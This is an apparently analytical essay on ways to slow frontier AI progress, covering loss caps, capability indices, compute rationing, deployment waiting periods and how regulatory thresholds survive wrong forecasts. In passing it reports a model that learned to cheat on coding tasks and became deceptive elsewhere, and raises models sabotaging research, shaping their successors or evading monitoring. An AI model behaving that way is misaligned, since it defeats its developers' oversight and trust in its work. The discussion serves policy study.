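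Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on loss. The estimate used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its loss and release date. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (range 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. If the same holds for closed models, a cap on loss could at most halve the rate of progress. The effect might be smaller, because companies under a cap would put more effort into improvements it didn't limit. Ivanov adds that halving the pace may be the right amount of slowdown.

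### How to make a model look worse

Kaplan also objected that companies could shift their loss figure by changing how they train a model or format the test. Developers usually have an incentive to make their models look good on benchmarks, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make a model look bad, which is easier. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that can never write the letter Z has infinite perplexity but may still be extremely capable.

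A much subtler change would be enough. Suppose that on one token in every hundred, GPT-4.5 gave the correct token about a seventh of the probability it normally would. The loss on each of those tokens would rise by 2, so the average would rise by 0.02, from 0.876 to 0.896, and the model would pass a limit of 0.89. Users would hardly notice if the change affected only something trivial, such as spacing.

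Even honest companies cannot yet use a common limit. Each measures loss on its own code, so an outsider can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Ivanov tested every model on the same text and adjusted the scores for differences in how the models divide text. A regulator could do the same, but would need access to the pretrained models, which companies do not normally release.

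Kaplan's remaining objection is that if pretraining were capped, companies would rely more on reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous because it rewards whatever scores well, including cheating the developer didn't foresee. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive in other situations. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) highlights another problem raised in Anthropic's reply, that companies waiting at a limit could spend the time finding better ways to train, so progress might jump once the limit rose.

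Kaplan would combine measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic has offered to share such data with OpenAI and others. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how much of its research AI performs, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

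These objections rule out loss as the only measure. They are less of a problem for Pachocki's proposal, which already combined loss with other measurements. Loss can give a sign, months before training ends, that a new base model is unusually strong, and the 2026 figures suggest that such a sign would have been useful.

### Limits on a composite score

A limit on a composite capability index would sort the four OpenAI models correctly. If companies had set it at 140, it would have allowed GPT-4.5 and blocked o1 and o3. An index rises with progress from any source, as long as its benchmarks test the abilities that improve.

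A company can calculate a model's score only after training it, so the limit can delay the model's use but not its training. A company would also benefit from a low score, which it could get by testing carelessly. Anthropic's tests in 2024 left out simple techniques for drawing out a model's ability, though apparently not in order to score low.

The scores also depend on who calculates them. Anthropic's version of the index adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, to those that Epoch AI uses, so a score of 149 on one isn't equivalent to 149 on the other. A shared limit would need a single version, with some secret tests that companies could not prepare for.

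Equal steps on an index do not necessarily represent equal gains in ability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmarks can show that one model is better than another but not by how much. For some abilities, such as making scientific breakthroughs, going from no successes to a few matters far more than going from a few to many. A regulator can still use the order of the scores to set a limit, but it should be more cautious about claiming that the limit allows, say, half the usual rate of progress.

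An index limit that rises on a fixed schedule would again require a forecast. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the last two years it examined as in the previous two. A regulator who had set a schedule in early 2024 to match the existing trend would soon have been holding progress to about half its natural speed. If progress had slowed instead, the schedule would not have restrained anyone.

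### Rationing compute for research

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would rather limit the inputs to AI research. In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* that companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research. That would leave no more than 5% for everything else, including making models more capable.

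Safety research can also make models more capable, and an auditor might struggle to distinguish it from capability research. The August proposal would therefore require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety share. A company would have little reason to hide capability improvements in that share if its competitors could read about them.

By November the group had a simpler version. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed that companies disclose how they use their compute, that independent auditors check the figures, and that capabilities research use no more than a set share of the compute. They estimated that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration as AI improves itself, by about a year. They did not think a year would be enough and wanted governments to use it to establish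 a more lasting agreement.

A cap of this kind covers pretraining, reinforcement learning and experiments, so a company can't avoid it by moving work from one to another. But because it limits only a share of compute, capabilities research can still grow as the company's total compute grows. Suppose a company cuts that research from 66% of its compute to 15%, and its total compute grows 2.6-fold a year, as the world's AI chip capacity did in the year to November 2026. After about 19 months, the 15% share would provide as many operations as the 66% share did before the cap. With better algorithms, the company could match its earlier research output even sooner, because each operation would achieve more.

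Under the August proposal, the government would measure capabilities, perhaps with Epoch AI's index, and adjust the required shares. If progress turned out slower than feared, it could relax them. In the meantime, the chips would still serve customers and safety researchers, so an unnecessary cap would be less wasteful than leaving them idle.

Auditing is the main practical difficulty. In the fuller version of the November proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) concede that their basic method is not robust enough against companies determined to cheat. They think extra measures could limit the auditors' error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%.

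*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model of a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model's baseline, moving compute from customers to safety research early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower. These results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also cut capabilities research. They cast some doubt on plans that send most of the rationed compute to customers, though the percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions.

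Gan also considered companies that must commit to fixed shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be. Committing early worked nearly as well as waiting to find out, unless the safety work also made models more capable. A fixed share may therefore still work fairly well when a forecast about safety research is wrong. The exception matters because much safety research does make models more capable in practice.

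### Limits on the models that do research

Lifland and colleagues suggested another rule in August, under which companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The rule is meant to interrupt the loop in which a new model speeds up work on its successor. It would also give people time to study a model before it can sabotage research or try to shape the next model to suit itself.

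A rule that sets a waiting time adjusts to the pace of progress without amendment. The table shows how many times longer the METR time horizon of a company's newest model would be than that of a model old enough to use, if the horizon kept doubling smoothly at either the old or the new rate.

| Waiting period | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.05 times | 1.09 times |
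| 90 days | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 9 months | 2.4 times | 5.7 times |

A nine-month wait would therefore slow research much more at the faster rate. If progress nearly stopped, the older model would be almost as good as the new one and the rule would hardly slow research. The wait has the same effect whether a gain came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or some future method, as long as the gain is in the model itself. A company could still improve the tools around an old model or let it use more compute on each problem.

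elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, contrast this waiting time with a "freeze", which bars any model above a chosen level of capability from AI research. A freeze is an ordinary capability trigger and needs a reliable way to measure the level. They judge compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, because a cap slows research at once while a waiting period has more effect later.

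Either rule needs auditors who can see what a company's chips are doing. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that a company could otherwise run its newest model on machines that nobody monitored.

The AI Futures Project regards all these quantities as imperfect proxies for risk. Ideally, it would limit risk directly, for example to less than 1% existential risk per month, with independent assessors deciding whether a company complies. In principle, such a ceiling works whether progress is faster or slower than expected, and it covers dangers nobody had listed. But a company that stayed at 1% every month would accumulate a risk of about 11% in a year, so the ceiling is less strict than it sounds. It also depends on assessors making the kind of precise judgements that Anthropic found so difficult with its own capability triggers.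 Lifland and colleagues accept that the ceiling needs more preparation than their other rules and would be less robust if the government were incompetent or ill-intentioned.

### Amodei's principles for legislation

On 30 November, the same day as OpenAI's proposal, Amodei outlined a federal law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. The outline has five principles:

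- Companies must assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside organisations must test and audit frontier models.
- Evaluators must work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees.
- A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human intervention or understanding.
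- The government must be able to pace the frontier itself.

The speed limit is a waiting period like the AI Futures Project's, but shorter. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve later models. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially, so the law would not have to set the right length from the start.

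The phrase "significantly greater" could let a company avoid the waiting period by releasing a series of small improvements and arguing that none was significant on its own, even if together they amounted to a large one. Preventing this would require comparing each model with the last one that triggered a wait.

Amodei would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk, including those a company uses only internally, through a defined administrative process. He also favours stopping companies from training or using models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security improve to match. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks limits on research compute are more promising for now.

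That part of the outline resembles the pause commitment that Anthropic withdrew in February, but a law would also bind Anthropic's American competitors, whose behaviour was its main reason for withdrawing the commitment. Measurement would still be a problem, because officials would have to decide whether a model had passed a threshold, and Anthropic often could not tell whether its own models had.

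Amodei wants the federal law to be a floor that states could exceed in most areas, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they complied with it. Mowshowitz agrees on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). A federal floor would let states correct some federal thresholds that turned out to be too high. The FRONTIER Act would largely prevent such corrections.

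### The voluntary delays

Anthropic took two small steps without waiting for a law. It delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision.

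The company is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains any model that advances the frontier. During that time, it will not use the model in research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei described this as an experiment.

The AI Futures Project modelled both steps and the proposed law. The table gives Lifland's median estimates, assuming that the waiting periods apply to every improvement in a model throughout the period of rapid progress.

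| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week delay in pretraining postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's staff can keep improving their methods while they wait, so the run will start later but probably produce a better model than it would have in November. Companies waiting at a loss limit could also keep improving their methods.

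These estimates are very uncertain, but the ranking is plausible because the pretraining delay happens once, while a waiting period applies to each new model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, nevertheless dismissed the 14-day wait as hopelessly inadequate. Häggström optimistically assumed that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of self-improvement from the most dangerous models, so the waits would total 84 days.

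Lifland is less dismissive, partly because the experiment lets a company practise before a law requires something longer. Anthropic will have to decide which models advance the frontier, keep researchers from using them and find out how much work it loses by waiting. If it publishes the results, legislators will have some evidence for choosing a wait of 14 days, 90 days or nine months.

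## Design features that let a rule survive a wrong forecast

AI progress may soon make any waiting period legislators choose too short or needlessly long. Amodei's outline therefore lets an agency extend the wait. Legislators can also make a compute threshold adjustable, most simply with a formula that changes it every year.

### Four thresholds and two wrong forecasts

The earlier worked example can be used to compare such formulas, though it is an illustration and not a prediction. It assumes that the largest training run and the compute needed for a feared capability both start at 10^25 FLOP. The largest run then quadruples each year, while the compute needed falls by two-thirds a year.

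Suppose four legislatures set their thresholds differently. The first fixes its threshold at 10^25. The second starts at 10^25 and doubles the threshold every year. The third sets it at a tenth of the largest run to date. The fourth starts at 10^25 and divides the threshold by three every year to allow for efficiency gains. The table shows the thresholds after three years, first if the largest run grows as expected and then if it grows only 1.5-fold a year.

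| | Fourfold growth | 1.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run | 6.4 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Fixed threshold | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| Doubled each year | 8 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 |
| A tenth of the largest run | 6.4 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| Divided by three each year | 3.7 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^23 |

If growth matches the forecast, all four thresholds cover the largest runs, but only the last still covers the feared capability. If growth is slow, the doubling threshold covers no new model from the first year on, because it has risen to 2 × 10^25 while the largest run has reached only 1.5 × 10^25. The regulator would receive no notices, even about the most capable models.

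If efficiency improves tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, instead of threefold, the capability needs only 10^22 FLOP after three years. All four thresholds are then too high to catch it, the lowest by a factor of 37. About 53 A100 chips could perform 10^22 operations in a week at their rated speed, so a threshold low enough to catch the capability would also cover many university laboratories.

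The third legislature coped with slow growth because its threshold follows a measurement instead of a forecast. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that regulators account for efficiency by adjusting the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than the previous best. In the tenfold case, this could bring the threshold close to 10^22 if someone had tested the small models. But their threshold is meant to trigger a worldwide pause in training, and a pause at 10^22 would stop much ordinary research.

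If a threshold is tied to the largest training run, one company can move it for everyone. If the leader trained a model with 10^28 FLOP, the threshold would rise to 10^27, and a rival at 9 × 10^26 would have no duties. A regulator could reduce this effect by using the average of the five largest runs. The number of models covered would also remain uncertain. Kumar and Manning give a 90% interval of 6 to 35 a year for a threshold of this type.

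A rule that measures capability instead of compute still depends on the pace of progress. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests, and they acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope. If the best score rises 14 points in a year, the definition covers every system within 14 points of the leader. If it rises only 3, a system 4 points behind drops out, though it is no less dangerous than before.

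### Joining measures with "or" or "and"

No single-number formula handles every error, so a rule-maker can use several measures. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a rule could cover any system that crosses at least one of several thresholds, with one for general capability and others for particular dangers. The rule would then cover a specialised model that scores poorly on general tests but crosses a threshold for a particular danger.

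A rule that joins two measures with "or" covers any model that meets either one, so it can still catch a dangerous model that one measure misses. Joining them with "and" covers only models that meet both, which protects developers of harmless models when one measure catches too much. Suppose that each measure misses 30% of dangerous models and wrongly catches 10% of harmless ones, and that their errors are unrelated. The "or" rule would then miss 9% of dangerous models and wrongly catch 19% of harmless ones, while the "and" rule would miss 51% and wrongly catch 1%.

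| | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Either measure alone | 30% | 10% |
| Joined by "or" | 9% | 19% |
| Joined by "and" | 51% | 1% |

In practice, different measures often fail on the same models. Ansari lists four ways to reach frontier ability while staying below a compute threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a model, and using more compute on each answer. Several of these also save money, so a spending threshold would miss many of the same models. Adding a test of hacking ability would help more because it fails for different reasons.

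If a law applies only to developers that exceed thresholds on several measures at once, as SB 53's heavier duties do, a developer can avoid those duties by staying below whichever threshold is easiest to control, for example by delaying sales. If exceeding any one threshold is enough, legislators can gradually widen the law by adding measures that each look modest. Bommasani and colleagues advise choosing each measure to fit the law's purpose. Company size suits a law meant to spare start-ups, and dangerous abilities suit one meant to prevent misuse. A law could therefore cover large developers above a compute threshold, plus any developer whose model shows a dangerous ability.

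### Presumptions and duties in steps

A rule-maker can also accept a rough threshold and let developers contest it, as the EU does with its presumption of high-impact capabilities. A threshold set too low then does less harm, but officials must spend time on each case. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant exemptions quickly.

Aviation regulators have reduced disputes over updated software tools by defining in advance which changes require a new assessment. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the standard, which covers tools that engineers use to build aircraft systems and puts the burden of proof on the applicant. An AI law could do the same when a developer claims that an updated model is still harmless.

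Large companies may abuse the procedure by contesting everything, which would tie up a small office. A presumption also doesn't cover models that the threshold misses, so a body like the EU's scientific panel still has to point them out.

Duties that rise in steps reduce the harm from a misplaced threshold, because a mistake at the first step leads only to some unnecessary notices. Drug regulators have considered a version of this called adaptive licensing, which Oye presented in *Lessons of the Past* (2016) at a conference on planned adaptive regulation. Regulators would approve a drug earlier but conditionally, limit it to patients for whom the benefits justify the risk, track those patients through registries and health records, and then adapt the licence.

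The danger is that regulators relax the first step and neglect the monitoring. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, explain why America's older system for monitoring approved drugs produced so little evidence. It relied on busy doctors to suspect that a drug had caused a problem, doubt their own choice of treatment, and take the time to write a report. An AI rule with a light first step needs a better source of information. Developers may also keep a model just below the next step, so the steps should be small enough that this gains them little.

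### What happens when the tests are unclear

A rule can state in advance what a developer must do if tests don't show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In such cases, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI applied its High-level safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. This protects against a wrong forecast about what the tests can show, but it means some safeguards will be unnecessary.

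The choice of default also affects how well developers test. A company benefits from weak tests if an unclear result lets it release its model without safeguards. Requiring safeguards after an unclear result gives the company a reason to design tests that can show the model doesn't need them. However, this strict default works poorly when it means halting development instead of adding an affordable safeguard.

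Clear evidence also goes out of date. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* recommends that a governance document state which events make its conclusions expire, the longest they can go unchecked if no such event occurs, and who must start the check. Brundage and colleagues propose similar conditions for audit findings, which would lapse automatically once a key assumption failed.

Suppose auditors find that a model cannot break into a corporate network with $100 of compute per attempt. If the company later lets users spend $10,000, the finding lapses and the strict default applies until someone repeats the test. Such a rule would cover capability gains from added inference compute. But repeated testing is expensive, and the parties can abuse the conditions by drafting them so narrowly that no finding ever lapses, or so broadly that every software update requires a new audit.

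### Delegated powers and expiry dates

Legislatures are slow to amend statutes, as the history of American computer exports showed, so many rules let an official change the threshold. This power protects against forecast errors in either direction if the official can both raise and lower the threshold, but the official may not use it. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act has no formula for adjusting its threshold automatically. Erben and colleagues recommended raising that threshold to 10^26 FLOP.

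A deadline makes it harder for the official responsible for a threshold to neglect it. A law could require the official to confirm or change the threshold by a set date each year and publish the reasons. If the official missed the date, a formula would set the threshold instead. The drawback is that some decisions will be hurried. Companies can also concentrate their lobbying on one person shortly before each deadline, which is easier than persuading a legislature.

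The law also has to say what the official should aim for. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the 10^26 threshold as intended to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. An official who followed that aim would stop monitoring known dangers once the threshold rose above the systems that pose them.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) recommends sunset and review clauses as automatic triggers for reassessment, so that obsolete rules do not stay in force through inertia. Sunset clauses are most useful when a predicted danger does not appear, because opponents of the rule don't have to assemble a majority to repeal it.

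If a rule expires unless it is renewed, a deadlocked legislature can lose a rule that it still needs. Opponents can threaten to block renewal to extract concessions, and companies may put off expensive preparations if they expect the rule to lapse. Renewal can also become routine. Congress extended its temporary relief from the alternative minimum tax for more than a decade before it fixed the underlying problem. A legislature could limit the damage by having a rule expire in stages, so that a ban becomes a licence requirement and later a duty to notify.

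### Whether scheduled reviews take place

Deadlines and review clauses are useful only if people follow them. McCray and colleagues examined 32 US federal initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment, and found only five with what they called planned adaptation, meaning a commitment in advance to re-examine a rule and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for the review. Six others were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and the researchers could not confirm that any agency had carried out those reviews.

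Later evidence from other governments is mixed. In Britain, many regulations require a review within five years. Gibson and Kenche's *Are regulations achieving their objectives?* (2024) compares the British record with those of several other governments. Gibson chaired the Regulatory Policy Committee, the watchdog that scrutinises the British reviews. The European Court of Auditors examined four departments of the European Commission in *Ex-post review of EU legislation*.

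| Programme | Were the reviews done? | What followed? |
|---|---|---|
| UK reviews | Under 40% on time | Departments often left rules unchanged |
| European Commission reviews, 2013–2016 | 16 of 85 on time | Within six months, Parliament reacted to 17 of 77 and the Council to 27 |
| Australian reviews | Close to 100% completed | – |
| US air-quality reviews | Often later than the five-year limit | Officials changed many standards |

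The RPC had been reporting the British delays since 2021 (RPC, 2025). In 2023, environmental regulators found that the environment department had missed or delayed 49 of its 56 required reviews and that the other seven were not yet due (Local Government Lawyer, *Regulator criticises Government departments for failing to hold post-implementation reviews*). Pressure then helped reduce the backlog. The department had nearly cleared its own by the end of 2025, and the total across government fell from over 80 reviews to 47 during that year.

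But RPC's *Progress stalls on post-implementation reviews* (2026) still counted 47 overdue reviews the following May, because more had missed their deadlines. The science and technology department, which is responsible for AI policy, had missed a deadline in April and had four reviews outstanding.

Gibson and Kenche attribute the neglect of regulatory reviews to limited political benefit, other priorities and the fear of exposing past failures. Australia does better partly because it requires reviews only for regulations that have substantial effects or whose original analysis was missing or inadequate. It also publishes a list of missing reviews, and the prime minister's department presses ministers to finish overdue ones.

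RPC's *From review to reform* says that reviews often find a regulation working less well than it should, "and yet nothing changes". The European auditors give the example of a November 2013 Commission review, which acknowledged that the official emissions test for cars might not represent real driving, so actual emissions could exceed the legal limits. Two months later, the Commission ignored this finding in its analysis for a new law on vehicle emissions. The Dieselgate emissions scandal broke in September 2015.

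The best example of a rule that outlasted an inadequate proxy is the US limit on particles in the air. Officials first measured all suspended particles, then only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5, as studies linked the smaller ones more strongly to illness. A compute threshold may need the same kind of revision. McCray and colleagues cite estimates that together attribute about two-thirds of the measured benefits of all federal regulation to controlling these particles.

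Three features of that programme probably helped. Congress required the reviews, and opponents could sue the agency when it was late. Congress also paid for ten years of research for the coming reviews. A committee of outside scientists checked the evidence before officials considered whether to change the standard. All five programmes that McCray and colleagues identified separate the people who assess the evidence from those who decide on the rule.

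### Preparing for events instead of dates

A review every five years is too slow for AI. If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year, it grows 3,125-fold between reviews. But if reviews are held earlier, officials may have little evidence to work with. Gibson and Kenche warn that a premature review can be worse than none, since it uses up resources and may prevent a better one later.

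Flood planners have developed a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. They map several possible sequences of measures, estimate the conditions in which each measure would stop working, and watch for early signs of those conditions. For example, a city might raise its dykes now and reserve land for a barrier it will build only if the sea rises by a certain amount. The planners do not need to predict when that will happen, but they must notice the signs early enough to build the barrier in time.

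An AI regulator could begin by requiring notice of training runs above 10^25 FLOP, and plan to add capability tests for smaller models once one of those models matched the previous year's best at hacking. Suppose the tests take 18 months to build, and the regulator expects to need them when the largest run reaches 10^28 FLOP. At fivefold yearly growth, runs grow about 11-fold in 18 months, so work must start when the largest run reaches about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If runs grow faster, the tests will be late. A cautious regulator would start sooner and accept that some of the work may prove unnecessary.

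This approach protects better against errors about timing than against a change in the source of progress, which may leave planners watching for the wrong sign. Those whom the next measure would burden can also dispute whether the sign has appeared.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Someone must be able to investigate an unexpected kind of danger and act on it. America's National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to examine every civil aviation accident, and also studies near misses, so it does not need to predict why the next aircraft will crash. Congress made it independent of the Department of Transportation in 1975, after cargo door failures on DC-10 aircraft led to charges that officials had resisted the board's recommendations. According to a congressional report cited by McCray and colleagues, authorities had carried out over 80% of the board's more than 10,000 recommendations.

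Bommasani and colleagues propose a comparable reporting system for AI. Developers would have to report harmful incidents, and users could report them voluntarily. Regulators would define an incident by the harm done, such as injury or damage to property, so they would not have to list every cause beforehand. They would start with a narrow definition to avoid being overwhelmed by trivial reports and widen it as they learned more.

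An incident-reporting system needs permanent staff, and incidents can be under-reported even when reporting is mandatory. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest giving some legal protection to those who report. A more basic limitation is that the first report may come only after serious harm, so near misses and tests inside companies are especially important for the catastrophic risks that many AI rules address.

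A general power to restrict unlisted dangers closes more gaps, but officials could use it against a company they dislike, and developers can't tell in advance what it requires. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026) acknowledges that lawmakers can't remove all legal uncertainty beforehand, but argues that this doesn't justify deliberately vague requirements. One compromise would let officials impose an emergency restriction for 60 days, then require them to either publish a standard or lift the restriction.

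### Promises that depend on rivals

A company or country may hesitate to bind itself if its rivals remain free. An escape clause such as Anthropic's or OpenAI's protects it against a wrong forecast of what its rivals will do. But the clause also means the promise may fail when competition has made it most important.

The chance that rivals' actions will free a company from its promise depends heavily on how the exception is worded. Suppose the company has five rivals, each with an independent 20% chance of releasing a dangerous model without safeguards. If one such release frees the company, the chance is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If at least three rivals must do so, the chance is about 6%. The stricter wording makes the promise much more durable, but it also binds the company even after two rivals have released such models. These figures are only illustrative, because real companies copy one another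 and their decisions aren't independent.

If a company is the judge of its rivals' conduct, it can abuse the clause by acting on a rumour. Independent auditors with access to confidential information, as Brundage and colleagues propose, could confirm whether the condition has been met. The promise would also be stronger if it applied in full again once the rival added safeguards.

International law has a similar tension, because countries must respect their treaties but may sometimes escape an obligation when conditions have changed. McCray and colleagues point out that some agreements, including the Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, provide for changes in response to new information. Countries can then adjust their duties together, without each deciding alone that the old ones no longer apply.

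### Flexibility and commitment

The main objection to all these features is that a rule that is easy to change is also easy to weaken. Companies have more money and technical staff than most of their critics, so they may get their way if officials reopen the rule every year. McCray and colleagues suspect that this is why public-interest groups avoid supporting regular reviews. They also think that companies often prefer a poor but stable rule to one that keeps disrupting their plans. *Dynamic Rulemaking*, a study of how American agencies revise their rules, lists instability and departure from the statute's goals among the risks of such revision.

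Flexibility can also lead companies to prepare less. Suppose a company can build a required safeguard now for $100 million or rush to build it in two years for $180 million. If it cares only about expected cost, it will build now only if it thinks the rule has at least a 56% chance of surviving. If many companies wait because they expect the rule to be weakened, they will all be unprepared when the duty begins and will have a strong reason to lobby against it, which can help to weaken it.

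Officials may also react too readily to new evidence. Harris observed in *Environmental Policy Making* that when uncertainty is extreme, even a little new information can overwhelm what decision-makers previously believed. Preliminary findings and false alarms can then trigger regulation or stifle it. AI regulators are particularly prone to this because a single model can appear to overturn a trend. They could require two independent tests before changing an expensive duty, though this would slow their response.

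Defenders of flexibility reply that companies will break a rigid promise once it becomes too hard to keep, and that people will then trust the next promise less. Anthropic's pause commitment only partly supports this, because the company could rewrite its own policy without advance notice. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept the commitment if withdrawing it had been harder.

A rigid rule also discourages research. McCray and colleagues argue that once officials present a decision as permanent, neither agencies nor outside funders have much reason to investigate whether its assumptions were right. A scheduled decision gives them a date by which better evidence will be useful. This argument for flexibility is stronger in AI than in most fields because the tests that a good threshold needs are still poor.

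The objection about lobbying is persuasive mainly for decisions about whether to keep a duty. A legislature can write the duty, the purpose and the procedure into law while letting officials change the threshold or replace the metric it uses. It can also set stricter requirements for some changes than for others. For instance, officials might be allowed to correct a faulty test at once but have to publish their evidence and wait 90 days before exempting models that the rule already covers. This would make weakening the rule slower and more visible, but it would also prolong the burden on developers when the threshold was too low.
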